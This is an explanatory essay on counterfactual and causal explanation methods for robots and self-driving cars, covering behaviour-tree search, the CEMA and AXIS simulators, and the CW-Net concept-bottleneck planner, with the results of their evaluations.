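The program gets the rules for what each leaf decides by running the leaf's own code on changed inputs, so nobody has to write them out. The main reason to trust the method's account of a choice is that the code that chose the action also computes what the robot would have chosen with different inputs. The method works less directly for physical results. A program can rerun the decision to grasp a cup, but it needs a simulation or some other model of the cup to find out whether a different grasp would have held.

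### Four changes and one answer

Love and colleagues demonstrate the search on a tree with five nodes. The fallback node at the top has two children, a sequence node and an action, L2. The sequence node also has two children, a condition, L0, and an action, L1. L0 returns Success if the variable Xa is true. Xa is false, so L0 returns Failure, and the question is why it returned Failure and not Success.

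The program keeps only the variables that can affect L0's return value. There are four, each true or false, so there are four ways to change just one variable.

| Do-operation | What L0 then returns | Is this the foil? |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback node does not execute | Invalid | No |
| Sequence node does not execute | Invalid | No |
| L0 does not execute | Invalid | No |
| Xa is true | Success | Yes |

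The answer is that L0 failed because Xa was false, and would have succeeded had Xa been true. The other three changes also prevent the failure, but only by stopping the tick before it reaches L0. The foil is that L0 succeeds, which rules them out. If the question had been why L0 failed rather than doing anything else, all four changes would have counted, and one answer would have been that L0 failed because it ran.

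Other questions about the same tree have several answers. L2 chooses between two actions by reading Xd, which is always the opposite of Xb. For the question of why L2 chose the first action, the search returns three answers: Xd was true, Xb was false at one point during the tick, and Xb was false at another. The first answer is the immediate cause, and the other two are earlier causes.

Some questions need a pair of changes. In the example, a variable Xc is true only if Xa and Xb are both true, and both are false. The question of why Xc was false has one answer, which contains the changes to both Xa and Xb. The shut door and the eight people have the same structure, so one might expect the method to handle them equally well.

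Suppose the colleague asks the robot why it didn't take the short corridor. Neither opening the door nor removing four people is enough by itself, but forcing the headcount check to return Success is. The next node in the sequence runs whenever the check has returned Success, and a do-operation can set that result even though the check never ran. The search therefore stops at single changes, and the robot answers that it took the long way because the headcount check didn't succeed.

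That answer is correct, but the colleague can't act on it. If they then ask why the check didn't succeed, no single change would have been enough. Some pairs of changes would have been, including the useful one, where the door is open and fewer than five people are inside. The method counts forcing a return value inside the program as one change, just as it counts opening a door, so the shortest answer may be one that only a programmer can use.

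### "The user's frustration was 0.8"

The main example that Love and colleagues use is a robot that runs memory exercises. It presents a sequence of symbols, and the user repeats it back. After a mistake, the robot can repeat the sequence or end the task. Suppose it ends the task, and a caregiver asks why it did that rather than repeat the sequence. The formal explanation has three parts:

- Reason: frustration = 0.8
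- Change: frustration ≤ 0.7
- Result: the robot repeats the sequence

The robot ended the task because the user's frustration level was 0.8. If the level had been 0.7 or lower, the robot would have repeated the sequence.

The real threshold may lie between 0.7 and 0.8, because the program has to divide a continuous variable into steps before it can search. The threshold is written into the node's code and is not a variable in the model, so the search can never produce the explanation that the robot would have continued if its designers had set a more tolerant limit. Yet changing that limit might be the easiest way to redirect the robot in future.

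The caregiver can then ask for the cause of that reason, such as why the frustration was 0.8 and not 0.7 or lower. How far back she can trace the causes depends on the model. In the tested version, frustration is part of the user's starting profile and no node in the tree changes it, so she probably can't trace it any further.

The node that decides between repeating and ending also reads how many errors the user made, and the causes of those errors can be traced further back. Suppose the robot ended the task because there were three errors. If the user asked why there were three, the program could answer that the sequence was eight symbols long, since length affects the user's accuracy. If the user then asked why the robot chose eight symbols rather than five, the answer might be that the user had made no errors on the previous sequence. Each variable starts a tick with the value it had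 at the end of the previous one, so the program can look for earlier causes by running the same search on the earlier tick.

Such a chain can show the caregiver that the robot made the task too hard, which she wouldn't learn from the number of errors alone. But it only answers what Marfil and colleagues call local questions, which are about a specific decision, and not global ones, which are about how the robot decides in general. Someone who wants to know when the robot gives up on people will have to piece that together from several local answers.

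### What the search guarantees

Every explanation is valid, meaning that the proposed change produces the foil, because the program has tried it. Every explanation is also minimal, because the search tries smaller numbers of changes first. When the search finds an answer, it still goes through all combinations of that size, so it doesn't miss an alternative of the same size. These properties hold within the model, which may be wrong about the world.

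The search does not check whether a change is plausible, so the robot could explain a decision by saying that a user with severe memory loss would have needed a perfect memory for the foil to occur. It also does not prefer reasons with discriminative power, where any other value of the variable would have led to the foil. The designers ruled out some changes by hand. In the memory exercise, for example, the search cannot directly change the sequence the user recites or the random seeds that add noise to the user's performance.

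The amount of work depends mostly on how many variables lie upstream of the question and how many changes the answer needs. With n upstream variables that each have k other possible values, there are

- n × k single changes
- n(n − 1)/2 × k² pairs

and so on for larger combinations. For 20 variables with three other values each, that gives 60 single changes, 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. Questions about nodes on the left of the tree are cheaper, because less has happened by the time those nodes run.

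### Finding a cause that the researchers planted

To test whether the search finds real causes, Love and colleagues ran a simulation twice, changing one variable's starting value between the runs. They found the first point where the robot's behavior differed and asked why it acted as it did in the altered run and not as it had in the original. The search passed if the reasons it returned included the changed variable.

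They first did this with 450 randomly generated combinations of tree and environment. In 1,094 of the 1,800 runs, the change made no difference to the robot's behaviour. The search found the changed variable in all 706 of the other runs.

The memory exercise was a larger test. Its tree has 33 nodes and its state has 26 variables, which together produce a causal model with 177 variables and 406 arrows. The default simulated user had attention, reactivity and memory of 0.8 and no frustration. The researchers changed one attribute at a time, setting frustration to 1 or one of the others to 0, and tested each change with 50 random seeds. Behaviour differed in 196 of the 200 comparisons, and the search found the cause in all 196.

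| Attribute changed | Changes tried (mean) | Explanations returned (mean) | Most explanations returned | Time (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 399 | 1.1 | 7 | 0.71 s |
| Attention | 322 | 11.2 | 21 | 0.55 s |
| Reactivity | 140 | 7.3 | 37 | 0.08 s |
| Memory | 407 | 18.6 | 37 | 0.74 s |

Only one node uses the frustration level, so a change in the robot's behaviour caused by frustration usually has just one explanation. Memory and the variables it affects influence five nodes, and a question about a forgetful user has more than 18 valid answers on average. The method can't choose among them. A caregiver can't use 37 explanations. A 2024 user study by Love and the same two colleagues suggested that counterfactual sentences can burden the listener, so even one explanation may be hard to follow.

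The perfect score is less surprising because the researchers wrote the rules of the simulated user and also gave those rules to the explanation program, so its state model was exactly right. The test shows that the algorithm works when its state model is correct, but it can't show how well it would work with a real patient.

The test also favours questions that can be answered with a single change. Because the two runs differ in one starting value, changing that value back will usually restore the original behaviour, and the search can stop at single changes. The times in the table are for such searches. If a question about this robot needed two changes, as the question about the delivery robot's corridor does, about 400 single changes could combine into nearly 80,000 pairs. At the same speed per change, that search would take more than two minutes.

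### Missing arrows and extra arrows

The arrows in the tree come from the program and are as reliable as the program's listing. The other arrows depend on what people have told the system, and the two kinds of mistake people can make there have quite different effects.

Extra arrows mostly slow the search. If nobody had recorded which variables each leaf reads and changes, the designers could connect every variable to every leaf, but the search would then try many pointless changes. It would still rarely return a false reason, because the program reruns the leaf's code, and changing a variable that the code never reads makes no difference.

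Missing arrows remove explanations. In the small tree, the action L1 can change Xb. If the designers leave out that arrow, the search can't trace the value of Xb back to L1. If they leave out the arrow from Xb to Xd, the answer to a question about L2 can still mention Xd, but not Xb or whatever set it. The person who asked sees a shorter list and can't tell that something is missing.

A missing arrow can also make an explanation false. Suppose the corridor door is shut, with three people inside and ten waiting to get in. A model with no arrow from the door to the headcount predicts that opening the door is enough to make the robot take the corridor. The robot gives that explanation, and a colleague opens the door. The ten people walk in, and the robot goes the long way. The explanation was valid in the model and correctly reported how the program uses the door and the headcount, but it was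 wrong about the office, where opening the door changed the headcount.

The robot presents explanations about its program and about people in the same form, but those about the program are much better supported. "The robot ended the task because its frustration variable was 0.8" is based on code and a stored record, while "The user made errors because the sequence was long" is based on the designers' theory of how memory works.

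### A language model with the same information

Instead of building a causal model, an engineer could give the tree and the record to a language model. Love and colleagues tried this in the memory exercise with two models they could run on their own hardware, phi4 (14 billion parameters) and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion). They gave each model descriptions of the task, the tree and the state model, along with the raw episodic memory and examples of correct explanations. They used one prompt to request a single reason and another to request several complete explanations.

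| Method | Changed variable found | Reasons naming a valid cause | Runs that named a non-existent variable | Time (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% | all, by construction | none | 0.5 s |
| phi4, single reason | 6% | 4% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| phi4, several explanations | 20% | 22% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, single reason | 45% | 59% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, several explanations | 53% | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

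The first column is a little unfair to a model that may give only one reason. When a question has 18 valid answers, the model can give one of them and still miss the variable that the researchers changed. The second column avoids this problem, and by that measure DeepSeek-R1 was right a little over half the time. Even when it named a valid cause, it often misreported the cause's recorded value. With the longer prompt, it gave the right value only 21 percent of the time.

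Some of the non-existent variables were naming errors that a human reader would forgive, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for a variable called UserEngagement. Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", matched nothing in the program.

The researchers conclude that causal search should identify the reasons, and that language models can help with the wording. The evidence supports this for small models given one long prompt, but it is of little use for judging the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the two tested. The researchers accept that splitting the work between several model calls might give better results, but they expect the models would still invent reasons.

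Even with a better language model, a listener still couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one by reading it. The researchers scored the models' answers by comparing them with the causes that the search had found. A robot could also check an answer before it speaks, by applying the language model's proposed change to the causal model and discarding the reason if the foil doesn't follow.

### From a spoken question to a formal one

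The search needs a question that asks why a specific variable had a specific value at a specific time, and not one of a given set of other values (the foils). People ask "What happened?" or "Why didn't you bring it?", so something has to work out which variable, time and foil they mean.

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem on a real TIAGo robot that helps in the home. The robot has a task planner and four skills, and each of these five parts has its own explainer. A selector looks for a part that has failed and passes the question to that part's explainer. If nothing has failed, a language model chooses the explainer. The causal method covers one skill, in which the robot finds a person, approaches, asks for help and confirms that the person has helped. When this skill fails, the program takes success as the foil, so the user doesn't have to state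 it. A language model then rewords the formal answer.

The researchers staged 20 situations in a studio apartment. Each had three versions of the task and three wordings of the question, for a total of 180 questions. The selector chose the right explainer for 179 of them. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced them. They counted an explanation as accurate if it contained the true root cause and no false statement.

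| System | Root cause found | Contained a false statement | Accurate | Time (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explainer chosen by the selector | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All explainers, merged by a language model | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One language model reading all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

All three systems used the language model phi4, which had done very badly on the memory exercise. Finding a failed step in logs is apparently much easier for it than working out what would have happened under different conditions. It was competitive on navigation and planning failures, and fell behind mainly on the skill that had the causal explainer.

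Merging all the explainers was worse than choosing one, even though the merged explanation nearly always included the right answer. In one case the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. The merged explanation included this cause, but also a false one, that the plan had been wrong. A person acting on it would unplug the robot and then waste time on the plan.

Assuming that the foil is success works when something has failed, but not when a caregiver asks why the robot chose an easy sequence over a hard one and either would have counted as success. *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) leaves turning spoken questions like hers into formal queries to future work. Until that works, the search's guarantees apply only after something else has correctly translated the question.

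### Chance, and nodes that the method can't handle

The method also needs every node to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result. Otherwise the search might identify a change as producing the foil when the difference was due to chance. In the memory exercise, the researchers controlled the noise in the user's performance by treating its random seeds as part of the state, but a real user has no seed to record. The likely solution is to replace the fixed rules with probabilities, as in the cube model.

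The method also doesn't yet cover parallel nodes, which run several children at once, or decorators. The gearbox robot's tree uses decorators to retry failed steps, so the causal search couldn't explain that tree as it stands. With the simpler method of Han and colleagues, the robot can explain the tree, and can tell a person that it is retrying a step and what went wrong on the last attempt.

Robots that plan their actions instead of following a tree can answer the same kind of question by replanning. Marfil and colleagues describe adding the user's foil, the alternative the user asked about, to the planning problem as a constraint. The planner solves the problem again, and the robot explains its choice by comparing the two plans.

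### What the robot believed

The sentence about frustration also depends on the robot knowing how frustrated the user is. The tested program could read the simulated user's frustration as a number, but a real robot would have to estimate it, perhaps from a face, a voice or a run of slow replies. The cause of the decision would then be the estimate, and the faithful explanation would be that the robot ended the task because it believed the user was frustrated.

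Love and colleagues plan to extend the method to such beliefs and their uncertainty, but have not yet done so. If a robot took one path because it was more confident that the path was clear, they want it to mention that confidence. They also want it to say "I thought you were frustrated" when its belief may differ from the user's own view. Its counterfactuals should be hedged too, for example by saying that the user would most likely have been happier with a pizza than with a salad. They suggest using a causal Bayesian network, which would need good probabilities, perhaps learned in simulation.

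The caregiver would need to know about the belief to redirect the robot. If the user really is frustrated, she can suggest a break and start again later. If he is calm and just has a stern face, a break will change nothing, and the robot will probably end the next exercise too. In that case she has to correct the robot's estimate, but she can't tell from "the user's frustration was 0.8" that the number might be wrong.

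## A driving program that finds reasons by simulating other outcomes

With the method of Love and colleagues, a behaviour tree supplies many of the arrows in its own causal model, but people still have to describe how the world outside the program works. On a road, they would have to describe how every car affects every other one, and do it again whenever a car arrives or leaves. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a program that needs no fixed causal graph, only a probabilistic model that can simulate a traffic scene from a given moment, with results that vary between runs.

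CEMA was tested on a simulated self-driving car with a planner called IGP2. The planner estimates the probability of each goal and path that a nearby vehicle might have. It then simulates the scene many times, each time drawing a goal and a path for every other vehicle and trying out manoeuvres for its own car, such as changing lanes or stopping. It scores these runs by time to the destination, forward and sideways acceleration, collisions, and whether the car arrives, and prefers the manoeuvres that score well. CEMA reuses the predictions and the scores.

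### A hundred alternative futures

Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. CEMA answers in six steps:

1. It takes the question as a structured query that gives the car, the action and the tense. In the tests, the researchers wrote these queries by hand.
2. It goes back to a moment before the lane change.
3. From there it simulates 100 futures, drawing new behaviour for the other vehicles each time.
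4. It marks each future with 1 if the car changes lanes in it and with 0 if it doesn't.
5. It ranks the factors that separate the two groups.
6. A rule-based sentence generator puts the top factors into English.

CEMA does the ranking in two ways. Explanations by goals, which the researchers call teleological, come from the planner's own scores. For each score r, CEMA computes

mean of r in futures with the lane change − mean of r in futures without it

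and puts the largest difference first. If that is time, the car changed lanes to arrive sooner. A difference in collisions would give a reason of safety, and one in acceleration a reason of comfort.

Explanations by the behaviour of other vehicles, which the researchers call mechanistic, come from a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a vehicle brakes, stops, turns or is slower than the self-driving car. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, predicts the lane change from them:

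P(lane change) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is 1 or 0, and the weights b give the ranking. CEMA fits one regression to the period before the lane change and another to the period after it. With a single regression, the effects of a vehicle that was fast at first and slow later could cancel out.

To find reasons related to the car's goals, CEMA goes back only to the start of the lane change. To find reasons related to other vehicles, it goes back further, to the start of the car's previous action, so that the traffic has time to develop differently.

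CEMA needs the 100 simulated futures to differ, but the planner often gives nearly all the probability to one prediction of what another driver will do. CEMA therefore makes the probabilities more even before sampling. With d options, a probability p becomes (p + α)/(1 + dα), where α is normally 0.1. If the planner gives a vehicle's three possible paths probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 percent, CEMA samples them at about 83, 8.5 and 8.5 percent. About 17 futures in 100 then contain an unlikely path, instead of two.

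### One lane change, four questions

In one test scenario, the self-driving car is approaching a junction in the right lane of a two-lane road. A faster car cuts in from the left lane and begins to slow. A display shows that the self-driving car is about to move left, and the passenger asks why.

CEMA answers that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal, since time was the score that differed most between the two groups of futures. When the passenger asks why changing lanes is quicker, CEMA uses the regression and answers that the other car will be slower. The passenger asks why again, and CEMA answers that the other car will brake and turn right. Finally, the passenger asks what would have happened if the other car hadn't changed lanes. CEMA searches its simulated futures for one in which that car stayed in its lane, and reports that the self-driving car would have gone straight.

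The passenger can't make the other car speed up, but she has learned that her own car is saving time. If she is in no hurry, she might want the planner to give time less weight. CEMA can't work out how much less weight would change what the car does, because it never varies the planner's weights on time, comfort and safety. Similarly, the behaviour-tree search couldn't work out the effect of changing the frustration threshold in the memory exercise, because it never varied that threshold.

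### More traffic, fewer futures and worse predictions

Gyevnar and colleagues found that CEMA's answers in four scenarios agreed with explanations from the people who designed the planner. This is decent evidence that CEMA finds the reasons those designers would give. But two of the designers also worked on CEMA, and the paper gives no score for how often the answers agreed.

The researchers then added traffic to the lane-change scenario by widening the road and putting 20 vehicles on it, which gave the regression 180 features, most of them irrelevant. CEMA still ranked the same causes highest. It also did so in the other scenarios, with 16 vehicles in two of them and four in a cramped roundabout. This is a fairly demanding test, because with only 100 futures the regression could easily have picked up chance patterns among 180 features. But the researchers had arranged the extra traffic so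 that the car would act as before. The test therefore shows that irrelevant vehicles don't hide a cause. It doesn't show how well CEMA would work if several vehicles jointly produced the action.

CEMA also found the right causes with far fewer than 100 futures, though its weights were less certain. To imitate a poor prediction model, the researchers raised α from 0 to about 32, which made the three paths in the example above almost equally likely. The weights hardly changed, roughly as expected if the car responds to a braking vehicle the same way no matter how often braking occurs. The test changed how often each path came up, but the set of possible paths and the planner's response to them stayed the same.

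### Two hundred people rate the explanations

For the user study, 54 people watched animations of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. The researchers kept 25 good explanations for each scenario and mixed them with five from CEMA. Another 200 people each watched two scenarios and rated ten explanations per scenario, from 1 to 5, on how well they explained what the car did. Half of these people saw CEMA's explanations in bold, with a note that the car had generated them.

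The coefficients in the paper's appendix give these average ratings for people who had never used a driver-assistance system or a self-driving car:

| | CEMA's explanations | Explanations by people |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| No bold type | 3.09 | 3.10 |

Ratings of CEMA's explanations and the human-written ones did not differ significantly (p = 0.21), but the bold type had a significant effect (p = 0.02). According to the main text, this was because people rated human explanations lower when nothing was in bold. In the appendix, however, the change was mainly in CEMA's ratings, which were about 0.2 higher when people knew that the explanations came from the car. Without the label, people rated the two kinds equally. That is a good result for a sentence generator with a small vocabulary, though the human writers were laypeople who had only seen a short animation.

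Half of the 200 participants answered nine questions about their trust in self-driving cars before seeing any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, on a five-point scale. Everyone in that group had read explanations by people as well as by CEMA, so the difference can't be credited to CEMA alone. Trust also stayed low, and several participants commented that they would prefer a more cautious car.

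*Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, Gyevnar's summary of his doctoral work, presents such explanations as a response to the erosion of human oversight. The study didn't test oversight, because nobody had to predict the car's next move or decide whether to take over.

### Why people like to hear about goals

The same group later asked which kinds of explanation people prefer. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025), 382 people rated 986 explanations that other people had written about 14 driving scenes. The writers had answered three questions: why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, what influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Raters liked the answers about changes to the scene least, by a small but reliable margin. The best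 predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals. It made no difference whether the writer believed a human or a computer was driving.

Someone who wants to redirect a car needs an answer to the third question, the one raters liked least. But earlier experiments with simpler systems, such as a program that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, found that counterfactual explanations were more satisfying and helped people predict what the system would do. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence against using counterfactual explanations when someone has to act.

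A goal such as arriving sooner can cause a lane change, even though the arrival comes later, because the planner does its calculation before the car changes lanes. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a car that stops for pedestrians because it computed that not stopping would have worse consequences. By this standard, CEMA's goal explanations are faithful if the differences in scores match the ones that decided the planner's choice.

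Explanations by goals are harder to check when nobody has access to the planner. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a method that uses recordings of real driving. It counts how often the car takes each action in each kind of situation. A researcher then proposes a desire, such as letting a pedestrian cross, and the method computes the probability that the car will fulfil it. If the probability is high, the method explains the car's action by saying that the car intended to fulfil that desire. But the probability can be high either because the car was trying to reach the outcome or because the outcome was easy to reach, and Montese is working on a second measure to separate the two. Until that measure is available, an explanation such as "the car stopped because it intended to avoid a collision" could well be a rationalisation.

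Montese also objects that methods like CEMA assume a single goal, or consider only the most probable ones. A car may have two goals, changing lanes and staying safe, and abandon the lane change when another vehicle swerves in. CEMA can rank safety above time, but it cannot report that the car's priorities changed during the maneuver.

### A language model that questions the simulator

CEMA's successor, AXIS, first appeared in 2025. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, replace the regression with a language model that chooses which alternatives to simulate. It has four commands:

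- *remove* takes a vehicle out of the scene from the start
- *whatif* makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre at a given time
- *add* puts in a new vehicle with its own destination
- *what* looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time

The language model reads a description of the scene and the user's question, and picks a command. The simulator runs the changed scene and returns the vehicles' movements and the car's scores as text. The language model then drafts an explanation and picks the next command. It can stop once it has enough information and must stop after ten rounds; on average, it took about five. It then writes a final answer from the whole exchange.

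In a version of the lane-change scenario, the language model removed the car that cut in, and the self-driving car stayed in its lane. The language model then put the other car back and made the self-driving car stay in its lane, which led to worse scores for safety and efficiency. Both changes are do-operations. But the language model also concluded that a third vehicle had no influence after only looking up that it was giving way, when removing that vehicle would have tested the conclusion.

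The researchers ran AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios, with up to three questions each. They compared AXIS with the same language models given the scene description but no simulator. In place of human raters, another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the researchers' own explanation and used the answer to predict the car's goal and next action.

| Language model | Correctness, alone → with simulator | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
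|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without an explanation, the judge correctly predicted the goal 56 percent of the time and the next action 53 percent of the time. These percentages are consistent with a total of about 22 questions, so a rise of 14 points means three more correct answers.

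Correctness rose for every language model, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, the researchers reported the draft that the judge had scored highest across all rounds, while the language model without AXIS had one attempt. Picking the best of five drafts would raise the score somewhat even if the simulator contributed nothing. A passenger would get the final draft, which may not be the best one, because the drafts did not improve steadily. In one round, Llama removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier queries and based its whole explanation on the result.

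AXIS did worst when another driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle, the kind of situation where a passenger would most want to know whether to take over. The language models seemed to assume that everybody follows the rules, so they never simulated a vehicle breaking them. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well issue more unusual commands.

### When a correlation across futures is a cause

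CEMA takes its ranking from a theory by Quillien and Lucas about how people choose which cause to mention. Gyevnár and colleagues illustrate the theory with a drunk driver who hits a tree. The crash would not have happened without the tree, but people blame the drinking because drunk drivers in similar situations crash whether or not that tree is there. CEMA also uses the correlations behind its ranking to decide whether something was a cause at all, which goes beyond the theory and requires further assumptions.

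The assumptions are mostly reasonable for the other vehicles. CEMA draws their paths at random, as the simulation of the falling cubes drew its offsets. So if the self-driving car changes lanes more often when another vehicle takes a certain path, that path caused the increase within the simulator.

It is harder to say which feature of the path mattered. A car that is about to turn right also brakes, so these two features nearly always occur together, and the regression can't reliably separate their effects on the planner. The feature "slower than the self-driving car" also depends on the self-driving car's own speed. If the self-driving car stays behind a slow vehicle, the two soon move at the same speed, but if it changes lanes, it pulls ahead and the other vehicle is then slower. The feature is therefore partly an effect of the lane change if it is measured after the lane change begins.

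The goal explanations rest on a weaker comparison. Gyevnar and colleagues model it on randomised trials, but CEMA lets the simulated car act and records whether it changed lanes, rather than assigning lane changes at random. The invented numbers below show how the comparison can go wrong if the car always takes the quicker option.

| The other car | Time if the car changes lanes | Time if it stays | What the car does |
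|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | 12 s | 18 s | changes lanes |
| keeps its speed | 11 s | 10 s | stays |

Futures with a lane change take 12 seconds on average and futures without one take 10, so changing lanes appears to add two seconds. On the actual road, where the other car brakes, changing lanes saves six seconds. CEMA got the direction of the effect right in its tests, probably because it goes back only to the start of the lane change, when the other car is already braking in most futures. Flattening the predictions makes the futures more varied, which should make the problem worse. The *whatif* command in AXIS avoids the problem by forcing the car to stay in its lane in the same traffic.

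But AXIS changes one thing at a time, so it can go wrong in cases like the shut door and the crowded corridor. If two slow vehicles are ahead and either would be enough to make the car change lanes, the language model may remove each in turn and conclude that neither mattered. CEMA should do better, because the two vehicles speed up together in some of its simulated futures, so it would probably give both some weight. It still wouldn't report that both have to speed up for the car to stay in its lane.

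Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, search over groups of objects instead. Their simulated car has a neural controller and crashes into an obstacle on a track. Their program removes obstacles and runs the same controller again, and it distinguishes two kinds of explanation:

- A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track.
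- A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the full track prevents the crash.

In the paper's example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore does not prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does. An engineer who wants to study the failure needs to know which obstacles reproduce it, while a person who wants to get the car past the obstacles needs to know which ones to remove. The definition of preventing a crash requires only that the car no longer fails in the same way, so it might hit obstacle 4 instead.

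### When the simulator and the planner differ

In the tests of CEMA and AXIS, the planning system that drove the car also produced the simulated futures. This gives their explanations much of the support that the behaviour-tree method gets from rerunning a node's own code. Yaacov and colleagues likewise run the car's actual controller.

Neither CEMA nor AXIS requires this. Gyevnár and colleagues assume a simulator that approximates how the traffic and the vehicles' decision-making work, and suggest learning one from data where data exist. An explanation from a learned simulator would report why the simulated car changes lanes. Suppose the real car moved left because its route required it, but the simulator learned from recordings in which cars usually move left to overtake. The program would then tell the passenger about a slow vehicle that played no part in the decision. This explanation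 would sound plausible, and running more simulations would only make the program more confident in it.

A more accurate traffic model can also make an explanation less faithful. Suppose the planner changed lanes because it wrongly predicted that the car ahead would brake and turn. A more accurate simulator would show that car continuing at full speed, so changing lanes would save no time in the simulated futures, and CEMA might miss the planner's actual reason. The simulator has to reproduce the planner's mistaken prediction to explain the decision, but it needs the accurate one to explain why the trip took longer than expected.

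This matters for a passenger judging whether the car is safe. In another of CEMA's scenarios, the car enters a junction without giving way, and the passenger asks whether that could have caused a collision. CEMA's answer is that there would have been no collision, because the other vehicle was turning left and had stopped. This answer is based on 100 futures simulated from the planner's own view of the traffic. If the true chance of a collision were 1 percent, 100 independent futures would contain no collision about 37 percent of the time. If the planner's predictions left out the possibility of the stopped vehicle pulling away, the simulations would show no collision, however many were run.

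## A self-driving car that shows its driver the concepts it acts on

CEMA and AXIS can explain a driving decision wrongly when their simulator differs from the car's planner. Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published a different approach, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), in *Nature* in September 2026. They rebuilt part of a planner so that it must choose the car's path through named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", and showed the strength of each concept on a screen. They tested CW-Net on a real robotaxi with a safety driver behind the wheel.

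### How the original planner chooses a path

The planner in these tests was an experimental one, modified from a system called DriveIRL. As Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, DriveIRL works in three stages:

1. It generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories, each giving a path and a speed for the next few seconds. They range from hard braking (−5 m/s²) to moderate acceleration (1.5 m/s²).
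2. A hand-written safety filter removes dangerous candidates. It checks whether the car could follow the candidate for one second, then brake firmly, and still stay 1.5 metres behind the vehicle ahead if that vehicle braked hard.
3. A neural network scores the remaining candidates, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

The network works from quantities such as the time to a collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the jerkiness of the ride. It turns each quantity into a rating y and adds the ratings up, using weights w that it has learned:

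r(τ) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

Here τ is a trajectory and r(τ) is its score, also called its reward. The network learned to score from more than 500 hours of human driving in Las Vegas. Its training assumes that a human driver picks trajectory τ with probability

P(τ) = exp r(τ) / (sum of exp r over all candidates)

and adjusts the network until the trajectories that people actually drove become likely.

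The starting quantities are easy to understand, but the network mixes them before it produces the ratings. A rating that started as "time to collision" also depends on all the other quantities, so a driver would learn very little from seeing the ratings on a screen.

### Two new parts at the end of the network

CW-Net keeps the trained network except for its last layer, and freezes it, so that nothing the network has learned changes. Two new parts replace the last layer. A concept classifier converts the network's internal values into a score for each named concept, and a new reward layer converts the concept scores into the score of the trajectory:

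scene and trajectory → frozen network → concept scores → reward layer → score of the trajectory

Only the new parts need training. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers used 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and designed CW-Net to mimic the decisions of the planner it replaced.

The layer of concept scores is a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named concepts through which a network's decision must pass, so Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful". *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) contrasts them with explanations in ordinary language, which people can understand but may be inaccurate. (Some newer models do write out their reasons before they act.) The system that explained the *Frogger* player's moves gave the same kind of reason no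 matter who had made the move. CW-Net can't do that, because the numbers on the screen are inputs to its choice of path.

The claim applies to the rebuilt planner, CW-Net, and less to the original, which made its decisions without concept scores. Tomov reports that CW-Net came within 1 percent of top driving algorithms in benchmark tests, but two planners can perform equally well overall and still brake in different places. To learn why the original planner braked at a given place, an engineer would first have to check that CW-Net brakes there too, and even then the two might brake for different reasons.

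### A stopped vehicle that wasn't there

Kenny and colleagues studied three kinds of stop on the road. In one, the car stopped near parked cars. In the other two, a visible object suggested one reason for the stop, but the screen indicated another.

One of these objects was a traffic cone. The car kept stopping near it, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. But the screen highlighted the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers took the cone away, the car still stopped. Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data, and says the explanation helped the team predict the behaviour and eventually fix it.

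A driver who blames the cone for the stop will relax once somebody has removed it, and will get ready for the car to stop at the next cone. A driver who has seen the screen and the test will expect the car to stop at that spot with or without a cone, and has no particular reason to worry about cones elsewhere.

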